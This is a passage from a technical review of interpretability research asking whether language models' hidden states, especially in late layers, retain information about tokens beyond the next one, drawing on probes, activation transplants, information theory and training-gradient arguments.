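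Layer 6 normally receives vectors from layer 5, and a vector from layer 27 may have a much larger norm or encode the same information along different directions. Success would show that the information is there, but failure could mean either that it is gone or that layer 6 cannot use it unless something first translates the vector.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran a version of this test on GPT-J, the model used in Future Lens. They took the hidden state at the last token of a subject, such as "States" in "United States", and inserted it at "x" in a prompt such as "The largest city in x". They counted the transplant as a success if the correct answer appeared within the next 20 tokens. They tried every combination of source and target layer on twelve sets of factual and commonsense questions.

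Success was highest when the source and target layers were both in the early to middle part of the model. It was lower for late target layers, which is the readout effect that they again attribute to the placeholder. It was also lower for late source layers, even when they counted a state as successful if any target layer produced the answer, so a shortage of layers cannot explain this second decline.

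This is the best evidence from transplants that late states in GPT-J differ from middle ones in what the model can get out of them. However, it concerns facts about a subject, and such a fact (the largest city in the United States, for example) is rarely the token two places after the subject. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also copied the vectors without translating them. They suspect that late states shift towards predicting the next token and that the facts become harder to access without necessarily being lost. Their comparison with linear probes trained on the same questions supports the second suspicion. The probes beat the transplants almost only at late source layers, so for some questions late states held information that a probe could find and the transplant could not.

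Biran, Gottesman and colleagues got a similar result in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which require the model to work out "John Lennon" on the way to "Yoko Ono". They inserted the hidden state at "Imagine" into a prompt that asks for a description and looked for "John Lennon" in the output. In LLaMA 2 13B, states from early layers often produced the name, but states from late layers did so almost only when they were inserted after the final layer and went straight to the output head. The late states apparently held the name in a form suited to the output head and of little use to the layers below it.

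States from later layers can still be useful to earlier ones. In a second experiment, Biran and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. They copied a state from a later layer into an earlier one, at the same position in the same prompt, and let the model continue. Across six models, this corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers. At the last position of the prompt, the successful states came mostly from upper layers and worked best when copied into lower ones.

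Biran and colleagues counted an answer as corrected if patching worked for any pair of layers. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, so some corrections may be due to chance. The patched run also still contains the whole question, so the result is a poor measure of what the state holds by itself. They think the model finds "John Lennon" too late and benefits from a second pass through the layers that store facts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes instead that the late state makes the early layers more likely to recall the final answer. In both explanations, the early layers can use something in a late state.

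Translating the hidden states before inserting them into the other prompt might make the test fairer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a learned affine map, the same kind of correction the tuned lens uses, to move states from a smaller model into a larger one of the same family. They recovered the +1 token best when they inserted the states at an early layer of the larger model. Nobody seems to have applied such a map to states from late layers to look for the +2 token.

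### Readers that take states from several layers

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built something close to the missing test for another purpose. An activation oracle is a language model that they fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The states always enter after the oracle's second layer, wherever they come from. If v is the state and h is the vector already at that position, the oracle continues with

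h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This rescales v to the length of h before adding it, which corrects one of the mismatches between layers. Fine-tuning can help with the others. In part of the training, the model predicts up to 20 tokens that come before or after a stretch of text, given only the states from that stretch.

An oracle of this kind processes a state through the same number of layers whether the state comes from an early layer or a late one. But Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on states from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through a model, and in GPT-J the highest of these would be layer 21. Their main evaluations used states from the halfway point and looked for things like a secret word that the model had learned to conceal. The design could be extended to the last layers and scored on the +2 token. It would then need to be compared with an oracle that is given only the +1 token, since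 a trained oracle can learn which words tend to follow which. The training task may also need to be improved. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with token prediction as a training objective and predicts that the largest improvements will come from replacing or improving it.

Another way to avoid the placeholder is to replace the states at every layer at once. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) copied the states from all layers at the blank line between two paragraphs into an otherwise empty prompt, then let the model write the next paragraph. To find out which layers mattered, they used two versions of a text, one about to turn to kidney disease and the other to monster trucks. They took the states up to some layer from one version and the rest from the other, and moved the boundary up through a 42-layer model.

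Layers 25 to 35 had the most influence on the topic, and layers below 25 had little. Influence also jumped at the output layer, which Pochinkov and colleagues attribute to that layer's direct effect on the first generated token. This matches the derivation above, since the last layer's state can affect later text only through that token. The most influential layers are about 60% to 80% of the way up, while the peak in Future Lens is halfway. The comparison is loose because this result rests on one pair of topics and concerns the subject of a paragraph, not a particular token. The experiment also measures only how much each layer influences later positions. A late layer could hold plenty of information about the topic and still have little influence, because few layers remain in which later positions can read it.

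The simplest way around the problem is a readout that does not need the upper layers. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies a linear version of Future Lens to the choice between "a" and "an". At the position where the model predicts the article, the word after the article is the +2 token. A linear map recovers that word from late-layer states, so these states can hold a readable +2 token. But the choice of article depends on how the following word begins, so the +2 token here helps to predict the +1 token. Late layers could therefore keep this word even if they kept only what was useful for predicting the +1 token.

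## Lost, re-coded or kept elsewhere: what lower accuracy can mean

If a readout finds "York" in GPT-J's state at layer 14 but not at layer 27, the later state may no longer contain any information about "York". Or it may contain the same information in a form the readout cannot use. The information may also be at other layers and positions, where the model can still access it. A lower score is consistent with all three cases, though very little information is ever lost in the literal sense.

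### Total and usable information

Two different prompts almost never produce the same final hidden state at their last token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this by treating the state as a smooth (strictly, real-analytic) function of the model's weights. For any two different prompts, the weights that make the states exactly equal form a set of measure zero. Random initialization has zero probability of landing in that set, and gradient descent does not move the weights into it. Billions of comparisons in six models found no two prompts with the same state.

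Because of the causal mask, GPT-J processes "in" as the last token of a prompt, so its last-layer state identifies the whole text "Madison Square Garden is located in". If GPT-J always picks its most probable token, that text determines the continuation. A reader with unlimited computing power and a copy of GPT-J could therefore work out "York" from the last-layer state with certainty. The same is true of the state at layer 14, since a model cut off after layer 14 is itself a transformer. By this measure, information about the +2 token does not decay between layer 14 and the last layer.

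The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but rounding can make two states identical. It also doesn't address how hard the input is to recover. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstruct a prompt with an algorithm that needs the states at every position, and they leave recovery from the last state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise states that only one text fits GPT-2's hidden states and that the difficulty is finding it efficiently.

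So the useful quantity is what a particular kind of reader can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the example of an encrypted message. It contains everything that the plain text does, but someone without the key learns nothing from it. For a set V of permitted readers, they define

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[X](Y) that any reader f in V can reach

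I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

Here X is the hidden state, Y is the +2 token, and f[X](Y) is the probability the reader assigns to the correct token. If V contains every possible function, I_V is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, I_V is how much a linear probe improves log loss over the unigram baseline, which ignores the state.

Processing a message cannot increase its Shannon information about something else, but it can increase the usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such a step as making existing information more usable without creating any. Encryption makes existing information less usable. When a probe's accuracy falls between layers 14 and 27, the information usable by linear readers has probably fallen, and the layers in between may have acted more like encryption than deletion.

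### How an update can hide information

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so it doesn't have to erase anything already there. Attention can even make "York" easier to read at "in" by copying information that was previously easy to extract only at "Garden". But an update can also make "York" harder to read without cancelling anything.

A change in scale can lower a probe's accuracy even when the information is still present. Suppose the part of the state that points to "York" keeps a length of 1 while the whole vector grows from 10 to 100. After the vector is normalized to a fixed length, the "York" part is a tenth as large as before. A linear probe can compensate with weights ten times as large. But if its training penalizes squared weights, the penalty for the same prediction is a hundred times as large, and training may reach a lower total loss with a probe that ignores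 the "York" part. A change of direction can make a fixed readout such as the logit lens fail, but a probe trained on the new layer can still recover the information.

Nonlinear changes can defeat even that probe. Suppose one coordinate s is +1 if the +2 token is "York" and −1 if it is not, with equal odds, and another coordinate r is +1 or −1 at random. A layer adds s·r − s to the first coordinate:

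(s, r) → (s·r, r)

Multiplying the two new coordinates gives back s, so no information is lost. But the best linear probe, judged by log loss, now assigns both answers equal probability. The information a linear probe can use has dropped from one bit to zero, while the total is still one bit.

The best measurements of re-coding in real models concern the +1 token. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained an affine reader for every layer on 226 million tokens, using the same form as the tuned lens, and compared it with the logit lens.

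They then tracked which directions of the hidden state the affine reader corrected most. These directions gradually settled over roughly the first 20% of layers, stayed fairly stable for the next 59%, and shifted again over the last 21%. During the middle phase, the affine reader's accuracy at +1 rose to about 56%, while the logit lens's accuracy was only 3% to 10%. The logit lens caught up in the last phase, reaching 30% to 50%. Much of the apparent late arrival of the +1 token is therefore a change in how the token is encoded.

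In the last phase, the updates grew to as much as ten times their earlier size, and in seven of the eight models they concentrated on fewer directions. Anything the state still held about "York" would have become a smaller share of the vector. At every depth the updates were nearly perpendicular to the existing state, so they did not cancel the state as a whole. But "York" may account for a tiny part of the vector, and an update could erase that part while staying almost perpendicular to the whole. The results of Lombardo and colleagues make re-coding a plausible cause of a late decline at +2, but they did not intervene on the models or train readers for the +2 token, so this explanation remains untested in their work.

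### Comparing layers fairly

Researchers can remove some of these effects by rescaling the states at every layer to the same average length, but this also shrinks the "York" part wherever the rest of the vector has grown. To compensate, they can choose the probe's learning rate and weight penalty separately for each layer, with the same number of trials for each. Lombardo and colleagues instead used identical settings at every layer, but settings that suit layer 14 may suit layer 27 badly.

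To look for nonlinear re-coding, researchers can train a small neural network alongside the linear probe. If the linear probe can no longer predict "York" but the network can, the information has changed form. However, a more powerful probe can learn more of the task itself instead of relying on what the model has encoded. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give each word a random label, so that every "in" might get the label 17, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe can do well only by memorising them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. When they tested probes for parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than neural networks of similar accuracy.

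The random-label control can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest among the probes compared, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. Random labels attached to words are easier to learn when the word is easy to identify from the state. This complicates comparisons between layers, because the current token becomes harder to identify near the end of a model. Control accuracy could fall there too, and selectivity would then rise even if the +2 token had become no easier to predict.

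*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* includes a control that may help with this problem. Its probes predict whether a transplanted state will lead the model to the right answer. States from some positions in the reasoning do this more often than others, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position and trained control probes with the same design and penalty. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls.

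For later tokens, one could shuffle the +2 labels among positions with the same +1 token. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn that "York" often follows "New", but nothing more about the +2 token. If a probe trained on the real labels did better, it would have to be using information in the state beyond the identity of the +1 token.

### What the state adds to the next token

That lead corresponds to a quantity with an exact definition, information beyond the next token:

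I(h; x+2 | x+1) = H(x+2 | x+1) − H(x+2 | x+1, h)

Here H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. The formula measures how much the state h reduces uncertainty about the +2 token when the +1 token is already known.

Suppose the text "She ordered a" continues with "hot" or "cold" equally often. The word after "hot" is "tea" 90% of the time and "beer" 10% of the time, and the odds are reversed after "cold". A state at "a" that contains only the next token lets a reader predict the drink with 90% accuracy. It reduces the uncertainty about the drink from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it provides 0.53 bits of information. But a reader who has already seen "hot" or "cold" learns nothing more from the state, so its information beyond the next token is zero.

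The table compares this state with three others.

| What the state at "a" contains | Accuracy at +2 | Information about +2 (bits) | Beyond the next token (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Only the +1 token | 90% | 0.53 | 0 |
| Only a hint of the drink, right 80% of the time | 80% | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| The drink itself | 100% | 1 | 0.47 |

Suppose a middle layer contains the hint and the last layer contains only the +1 token. Probe accuracy at +2 then rises from 80% to 90%, even though the state has lost all its information beyond the next token. Accuracy at +2 can also rise without any foresight. A layer that computes "hot" or "cold" and nothing else raises it by 40 points. If the +1 token becomes harder to read in the last layers, accuracy at +2 will fall even in a model that never looked further ahead.

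*Conditional probing* (2021) describes how to measure what the state adds to the +1 token. One probe gets only the +1 token, with zeros in place of the state, and a second probe gets both. The second probe's improvement in log loss estimates this. Subtracting the score for the +1 token alone from the score for the state alone does not give the same answer. The hint provides 0.28 bits by itself and the +1 token provides 0.53, so subtraction gives −0.25 bits, although the hint adds 0.10 bits to the +1 token. For the same reason, a probe that scores below a bigram baseline may still have found information that the +1 token does not provide.

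None of the probe studies described earlier reports this quantity by layer, and the transplants in Future Lens lack the control run needed to estimate it. The measurement also has to specify what decoder reads the state, because a decoder with unlimited computing power can identify the prompt from the state at any layer and so remove all the uncertainty that remains after the +1 token.

Ordinary +2 probes can miss this information completely. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences for which they could calculate what an ideal predictor must track. In one type of sequence, each pair of random bits is followed by a 1 if the bits differ or a 0 if they match. After the first bit of a pair, the +1 and +2 tokens are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a +2 probe can do no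 better than chance. But once the +1 token is known, the first bit determines the +2 token, so it carries a full bit of information about that token beyond what the +1 token provides.

Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for the ideal predictor's beliefs in the transformer's states. They found the beliefs when they joined the states from all layers into one vector, but not when they used the last layer alone. With a second type of sequence, in which different beliefs imply different odds for the next token, the beliefs were still readable in the last layer. The narrowing hypothesis predicts this difference, which is cleaner evidence than anything from GPT-J. But the models were very small, and linear regression cannot rule out that the last layer kept the missing distinctions in nonlinear form. By contrast, the last layer of Wu and colleagues' two-layer model still held a feature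 that was useful only for later answers.

### When information about the next token also declines

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) report in *The Generalization Ridge* that information about the +1 token itself declines in the late layers. Narrowing implies instead that this information increases, or at least holds steady, as information about later tokens fades. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as puzzles about family relations, commonsense questions and synthetic arithmetic. At each layer, they estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the embedding of the correct next token.

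Their method, InfoRidge, does not train a probe. It scales all vectors to length 1 and computes a similarity for every pair of examples, exp(−‖u − v‖²/2). Dividing the table of similarities by the sum of its diagonal gives a matrix G, whose entropy is

H(G) = −tr(G log G)

This entropy is high if the examples are spread out and low if they are alike. The estimate is then

I = H(G_state) + H(G_token) − H(G_state ∘ G_token)

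where ∘ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, before the same rescaling. The estimate tends to be high if examples with similar states also have similar next tokens. Each experiment used between 50 and 100 test examples.

In most of the experiments, the estimate rose through the early layers, peaked in the upper-middle ones and then declined. The table gives some of the figures for GPT-2 Small on arithmetic, where the task is to continue a sequence that advances in equal steps and wraps around at a fixed number. In the unfamiliar problems, the sequence wraps around at a different number from the one used in training. The accuracies are for predictions made directly from each layer.

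| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, familiar problems | Accuracy, unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.155 | 0% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.330 | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.330 | 100% | 42.9% |
| 12 | 0.150 | 100% | 41.4% |

The estimate falls by more than half between layers 11 and 12, but accuracy barely changes. On the familiar problems, accuracy is 100% at both layers, so both states contain all the information needed to choose the answer, and the true amount of that information cannot have fallen. Layers 7 and 12 have nearly the same estimate, although overall accuracy is near zero at layer 7 and about 70% at layer 12.

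The likely reason is that InfoRidge compares whole vectors. If the last layer adds a large component that all states share, the states end up close together and H(G_state) drops towards zero. The estimate drops with it, even if small differences still separate the possible answers perfectly. A linear reader can ignore the shared component. Chang and colleagues found the same trend with two other measures of similarity, but those compare whole vectors too.

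They interpret the decline as a shift from generalizing features to memorized ones. Their figures for arithmetic support this only in part. Accuracy on unfamiliar problems falls by 14 points between layers 10 and 11, where the estimate is flat, but by only 1.5 points between layers 11 and 12, where the estimate collapses.

Being next to the output head does not by itself cause the decline, either. When Chang and colleagues cut GPT-2 Small down to eight layers and fine-tuned it on the family puzzles, the estimate rose through the last layer. It had a shallow peak with nine layers and a clear one with all twelve. The decline may come from how pretraining shaped GPT-2's top layers, which the shorter versions lack. Training can also reverse the decline. When Chang and colleagues deliberately overfitted Llama 3.1 8B on the commonsense questions, the estimate rose again in the last layers.

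Accuracy depends on whether a reader can pick out the token, while InfoRidge depends on how closely the overall arrangement of the states matches that of the tokens. InfoRidge therefore does not contradict the finding that +1 accuracy in GPT-J peaks at the last layer, or the results from Lombardo and colleagues' affine readers, whose +1 accuracy rose with depth in all eight models.

Chang and colleagues extended the method to longer outputs, using 50-token news summaries from Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning. The target was the full reference summary, and the estimate again peaked in the early to middle layers and declined later. This seems closer to a result about future tokens, but the method cannot separate the +2 token from the +1 token or from those already written, because it averages similarity over all pairs of tokens in two summaries, regardless of order.

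If accuracy for the +1 and +2 tokens falls together on the same measure, the last layers have probably changed how they arrange the state as a whole. That pattern does not suggest that the +1 token gained at the expense of the +2 token. For the results to support narrowing, the +2 curve would have to fall while the +1 curve, measured in the same way on the same states, does not. The +2 curve would also have to fall when the reader is given the +1 token.

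### Recovering later tokens from the whole model

A probe reads one state at a time, but the model can use lower-layer states at every earlier position. Several methods for faster text generation rely on this when they have a model predict the +2 token before it has received the +1 token.

Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Knows the Future*, began by adding meaningless placeholder tokens to the end of a prompt and looking at the model's predictions at those positions. For the prompt "what is two plus two?", an ordinary pretrained model ranked the correct later tokens among its top 200. Those ranks are too low to be useful for generating text, but well above chance in a vocabulary of many thousands.

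They then froze the weights of Tulu3-8B, a model from the Llama 3 family, and trained small add-on matrices that act only at the placeholders, or masks. The training moved the correct tokens into the top 10. Another small network chooses each token based on the one before it. In the next run, the model compares these guesses with what it would have written one token at a time and keeps those before the first mismatch.

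The table gives the average number of tokens gained per run on 13 benchmarks. Ordinary generation would score 1.

| Masks | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per run | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.69 | 3.17 |

With eight masks, the average ranged from 1.91 tokens per run on questions about obscure facts to 5.35 on code. With one mask, a run can yield at most two tokens, so an average of 1.67 implies that the guess for the +2 token was right about two-thirds of the time. Common word pairs may account for some of this accuracy, because the network that chooses the token sees the +1 token. Samragh and colleagues also found that add-on matrices of rank 1, the smallest possible, still gave a reasonable speed-up. They take this as a sign that the pretrained model already contained most of the necessary knowledge.

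Goel, Gagrani and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing*, dispensed with training altogether. Their mask starts as the average of the prompt's token vectors, and they add it to frozen Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. In their main comparison, four models gained between 1.56 and 1.74 tokens per run. The model checks several candidates for the +2 token at once, so the results with one mask also show how highly it ranked the right one. These are the figures for Llama 3.1 8B:

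| Candidates for the +2 token | Tokens per run | Implied chance that the right token is among them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.42 | 42% |
| 14 | 1.62 | 62% |
| 29 | 1.73 | 73% |

The mask takes the place of the +1 token, which the model is not given. With the largest budget for candidates, three masks did worse than one (1.57 tokens per run against 1.73). Later tokens are presumably harder to guess, but using three masks also leaves fewer candidates for each token.

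Goel and colleagues also compared the mask's hidden state with the one the real +1 token would have produced at the same position. In Llama 3.2 3B, the two states grew more alike from layer 15 on. Their cosine similarity ended at about 0.45 when the model accepted the guess and 0.35 when the model rejected it. In the running example, the upper layers at the mask would be building a prediction of "York" without having received "New".

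None of this accuracy comes from the last-layer state at "in", because no other position can read that state. The masks would therefore work just as well even if a probe found nothing about "York" there. Their accuracy also doesn't show that a middle-layer state at "in" contained "York", because each mask adds a full column of computation, which could work out the answer directly from "Madison Square Garden". Goel and colleagues leave open how the relevant information gets into the mask's state. One test would be to block the mask's attention to "in" from a given layer upwards and measure how many fewer guesses the model accepts.

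## Why training may turn the last layers towards the next token

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its prediction errors. No later position can read the last-layer state at "in", so training cannot reduce errors in predicting "York" by adjusting that state. This is a reason to expect less information about later tokens in the final layers, but a limited one, because a model can keep information that no longer helps its predictions.

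### Which errors reach a hidden state

During pretraining, a model reads existing text and predicts every next token in it. Write ℓ(s) for the loss at position s, which is the negative log probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The training loss for a text of n predictions is the sum

ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(n)

In the running example, the loss at "in" is high if the model predicts "New" badly, and the loss at "New" is high if it predicts "York" badly.

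The gradient at a hidden state gives the change in the total loss for a small change in each of the state's numbers. Training works back from it to the weights that produced the state. For the state at position t after layer l:

gradient at h(t, l) = sum over all s ≥ t of ∂ℓ(s)/∂h(t, l)

The causal mask removes the losses before t. The term for s = t comes from the +1 token, the term for s = t+1 from the +2 token, and so on. A later loss contributes only if attention in some layer above l can carry the state to a later position. After the last layer L there is no such attention, which leaves a single term:

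gradient at h(t, L) = ∂ℓ(t)/∂h(t, L)

In GPT-J, the loss on "York" can therefore reach the state at "in" after every layer except the 28th. Having fewer attention layers above a state doesn't necessarily make the gradient smaller, since a single layer can carry a strong signal. So, strictly speaking, training stops rewarding stored information about "York" only at the last layer. A gradual decline from the middle layers is plausible, because later positions have few layers left in which to use information that is added late, but the formula doesn't imply it.

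When a model generates text, its last state at "in" also affects later tokens through the token it selects. In pretraining it has no such effect, because the next token is "New" whatever the model predicts. Reinforcement learning scores whole responses, so it can reward a token for its effect on the rest of the response. Even then, the reward affects the last state only through the probability of the next token.

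The formula for that remaining term shows what happens to leftover information. Ignoring normalization, it is

∂ℓ(t)/∂h(t, L) = sum over all tokens v of (p(v) − y(v)) · u(v)

Here p(v) is the predicted probability of token v, y(v) is 1 for the correct token and 0 otherwise, and u(v) is the row of the unembedding matrix for v. Suppose the correct token is "New", and GPT-J gives "New" a probability of 70%, "Manhattan" 20% and "York" 5%. Training pushes the state towards u("New") with strength 0.3, away from u("Manhattan") with strength 0.2, and away from u("York") with strength 0.05.

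Training therefore favors removing information about "York" if it makes the model predict "York" one token too early. If the information lies along directions that barely change the scores, training has almost no effect on it either way, and erasing it would take up weights that the layer could use for something else. The gradient argument predicts that training will not reward the last layer for keeping information about later tokens, but it predicts active removal only where the information disturbs the +1 prediction.

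Such information can reach the last layer for other reasons. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) divides the training signal into three parts relative to a chosen state. The direct part passes through the state to the +1 prediction, the pre-cached part passes through it and then through attention to later predictions, and the shared part bypasses it. For a last-layer state, the pre-cached part is zero, but the shared part isn't. A lower layer at "in" may have learned to compute something useful to later positions, and the residual stream can carry the result to the last layer. A model also uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful elsewhere may run at "in".

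### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Below the last layer, later losses can make a state more useful for predicting later tokens. Wu and colleagues tested how much this happens in practice. In what they call pre-caching, a model computes something at "in" because it will help predict "York", even if it does not help predict "New". The rival explanation, breadcrumbs, is that the features most useful for predicting "New" happen to help predict "York" too. A feature for famous places in Manhattan might help with both.

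To separate the two, they devised myopic training, which drops every term with s > t from the gradient. Attention at "New" can still read the states at "in", but the loss on "York" can no longer change how the model computes them. A myopic model can leave breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching. The myopia gap is the difference between its loss and an ordinary model's, and it is large if a task requires pre-caching.

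They first tried this on the two-layer transformer whose answers sometimes depend on the sines of the ten previous numbers. The transformer can easily compute one sine as each number arrives, but it would struggle to compute all ten at once when an answer needs them. The table gives the loss divided by the chance that an answer needs the sines.

| Chance that an answer needs the sines | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
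|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

A model that always answers zero scores 1.26, so the myopic models learned little or nothing about the sines. In the top row, there is about a 90% chance that none of the next ten answers depends on a given sine, but the ordinary model learned to compute it anyway. Later losses can evidently produce pre-caching even when it rarely helps.

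The result was different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a model with no access to earlier positions 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, which suggests that breadcrumbs account for most of what a small model passes on to later positions.

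A second comparison tests whether preparing for later tokens interferes with predicting the +1 token. Wu and colleagues trained another model that took its states at earlier positions from the frozen ordinary model. This model could devote all its computation to the +1 token, because the frozen one had already done any preparation. Its loss was 3.26, an improvement of only 0.02. Preparing for later tokens apparently reduces GPT-2's accuracy at +1 very little, so clearing away information about later tokens in the last layers would not help much. But the reduction would also be small if the last layers already clear away whatever interferes with that prediction.

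Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with and without the later terms in the gradient, and found that the importance of pre-caching grew with size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. These models had all been pretrained normally, so myopic training had to undo existing pre-caching and prevent more, and there may have been more to undo in the larger models. The 64-token texts may also understate the gap between myopic and ordinary training, because the myopic GPT-2 did better than the ordinary one at the start of a text and fell behind as the text went on. GPT-J is larger than any of these models, so the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to it.

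The myopia gap is a single number for a whole model, so it cannot show which layers pre-caching occurs in. Wu and colleagues trained probes at each layer, but for the sine task. Training +2 probes at each layer of an ordinary and a myopic language model would directly test whether pre-caching produces the middle-layer peak in Future Lens. If it does, the probes should do better on the ordinary model in the middle layers, and this advantage should shrink towards the final layers.

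### A change in the final layer alone

An experiment on distant context found a change in the layer where the gradient formula predicts one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described it in a post on how early layers process recent tokens. They ran a model on texts from the Pile, and then again on only the last five tokens of each. At each layer, they compared the final token's two hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 if removing the distant context did not change the state's direction. They subtracted the average state first, because a component common to all tokens would make any two states look alike.

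The similarity was highest in the earliest layers, fell gradually until about layer 10, and then stayed roughly level. It rose again in the final layer.

The team guesses that a state is used both to predict the next token and to pass information to later positions. Predicting the next token often requires only the last few words, while distant context may matter more for later tokens. By the last layers, the model could discard the distant context and focus on local word patterns. The team was surprised that the focus on the next token increased only in the final layer, because they had expected it to increase over the last several.

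The gradient formula makes the timing of the decay less surprising, because gradients from losses at later positions still reach the layer just below the last. If the training loss alone determined what each layer kept, the model would keep useful context until the last layer and drop it there.

However, the similarity can rise without any loss of information. Suppose each state is the sum of a local part, which is the same in both runs, and a distant part, which differs between them. Suppose also that the two distant parts are perpendicular to each other and to the local part. If all the parts have a length of 1, the cosine similarity is 1/(1+1) = 0.5. If the last layer doubles the local part and leaves the distant part unchanged, the similarity becomes 4/(4+1) = 0.8. The rise shows that the last layer gives more weight to local context, but not that it erases anything. Distant context also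 doesn't correspond neatly to later tokens. "York" is easy to guess from "New" alone, while a model may need distant context to predict the very next word.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, do propose active removal. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight models, which kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy without retraining. From this and other experiments they hypothesize four stages:

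- The earliest layers combine neighbouring tokens into larger units.
- The next layers build up features of the task and of the things the text mentions.
- From about halfway, the states align more closely with the vocabulary as the model assembles its prediction.
- The last layer sharpens the prediction by eliminating "obsolete features" that add noise to it.

The last stage is consistent with the formula for the gradient at the top of the model, which favours removing whatever disturbs the +1 prediction. But obsolete features could include many things other than information about later tokens. At "in", they might be features for the current word, or for a competing prediction such as "Manhattan" once the model predicts "New". To support the narrowing hypothesis, a study would need to identify what the last layer removes and show that this includes information about the +2 token.

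### Removing most of the computation at one position

Another approach is to remove most of what a model computes at one position and see which predictions get worse. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) did this with a 12-layer model built like the smallest GPT-2. The model has 46,080 components, each of which is either a feed-forward unit or a channel of an attention head.

For each prediction, Oskin found the components that supply 90% of the predicted token's score after positive and negative contributions cancel out, a median of 57 components. Oskin then removed everything else at that position and compared the damage with that from keeping 57 random components instead. Oskin measured damage at the current token as the fall in the correct token's lead over the highest-scoring alternative, and damage at later tokens as the rise in cross-entropy.

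| | Keep the 57 that matter | Keep 57 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at this token | 10.84 | 36.18 |
| Cost on the next 16 tokens | 0.090 | 0.071 |

Keeping the right components greatly reduced the damage to the current prediction but not to later ones. In a wider comparison, the median ratio between the two amounts of damage was 0.25 for the current token and 0.98 or 0.99 for windows of 16 to 512 later tokens. Oskin concludes that the rest of the model is not mainly holding information for later tokens.

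The comparison does not establish this. Both versions remove more than 99.8% of the components, so if those components held information for later tokens, both would lose it and predict those tokens equally badly. The equal results show only that the components behind "New" are no more useful for predicting later tokens than random ones. If anything, this counts against breadcrumbs, because under that hypothesis features that help predict "New" should also help at later positions.

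The size of the effect is more informative. Later predictions got only slightly worse when the model lost nearly all its computation at one position. But later positions could still use information from all the other positions, as well as the original vector for the token at the affected position. Averaging over 16 tokens can also hide a large effect on one of them. If the reported increase in loss is an average per token, a rise of 1.2 in the loss on "York" alone would add only 0.075 to it.

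Oskin removed components from all twelve layers at once, so these effects do not show how much each layer contributes. Even a breakdown by layer would be hard to use as evidence of narrowing. Removing last-layer components at "in" cannot affect predictions at later positions, so the effect on them would be zero in that layer whether or not the last state still contained information about "York".

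Another of Oskin's measurements does vary with depth. When Oskin added a direction to the residual stream before the second layer, about a tenth of it survived to the output head. The share rose with depth, reaching up to eight-tenths in the last third of the model, but fell at the top layer. The final layer also behaved differently from those just below it in the Google DeepMind experiment, but Oskin's directions were artificial and had no particular connection to later tokens.

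### Feeding late states back into the model

If late states lose information about later tokens because no later position uses it, a model that feeds its last state back in at the next position should keep more of that information. For example, if the last state at "in" were an input at "New", the loss on "York" would depend on that state, and training could favor keeping information about "York" in it. Probes should then find more information about the +2 token in the late layers of this model than in those of an ordinary model trained on the same data.

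In *T2MLR* (2026), Cai, Zhu and colleagues built models of this kind. They take the state after the last layer of a chosen block at one position and feed it into the first layer of that block at the next position. With a block from layer 13 to layer 18, for example, the state at "in" after layer 18 enters layer 13 at "New". They trained 30-layer models with about 136 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on seven benchmarks. An ordinary model scored 42.83.

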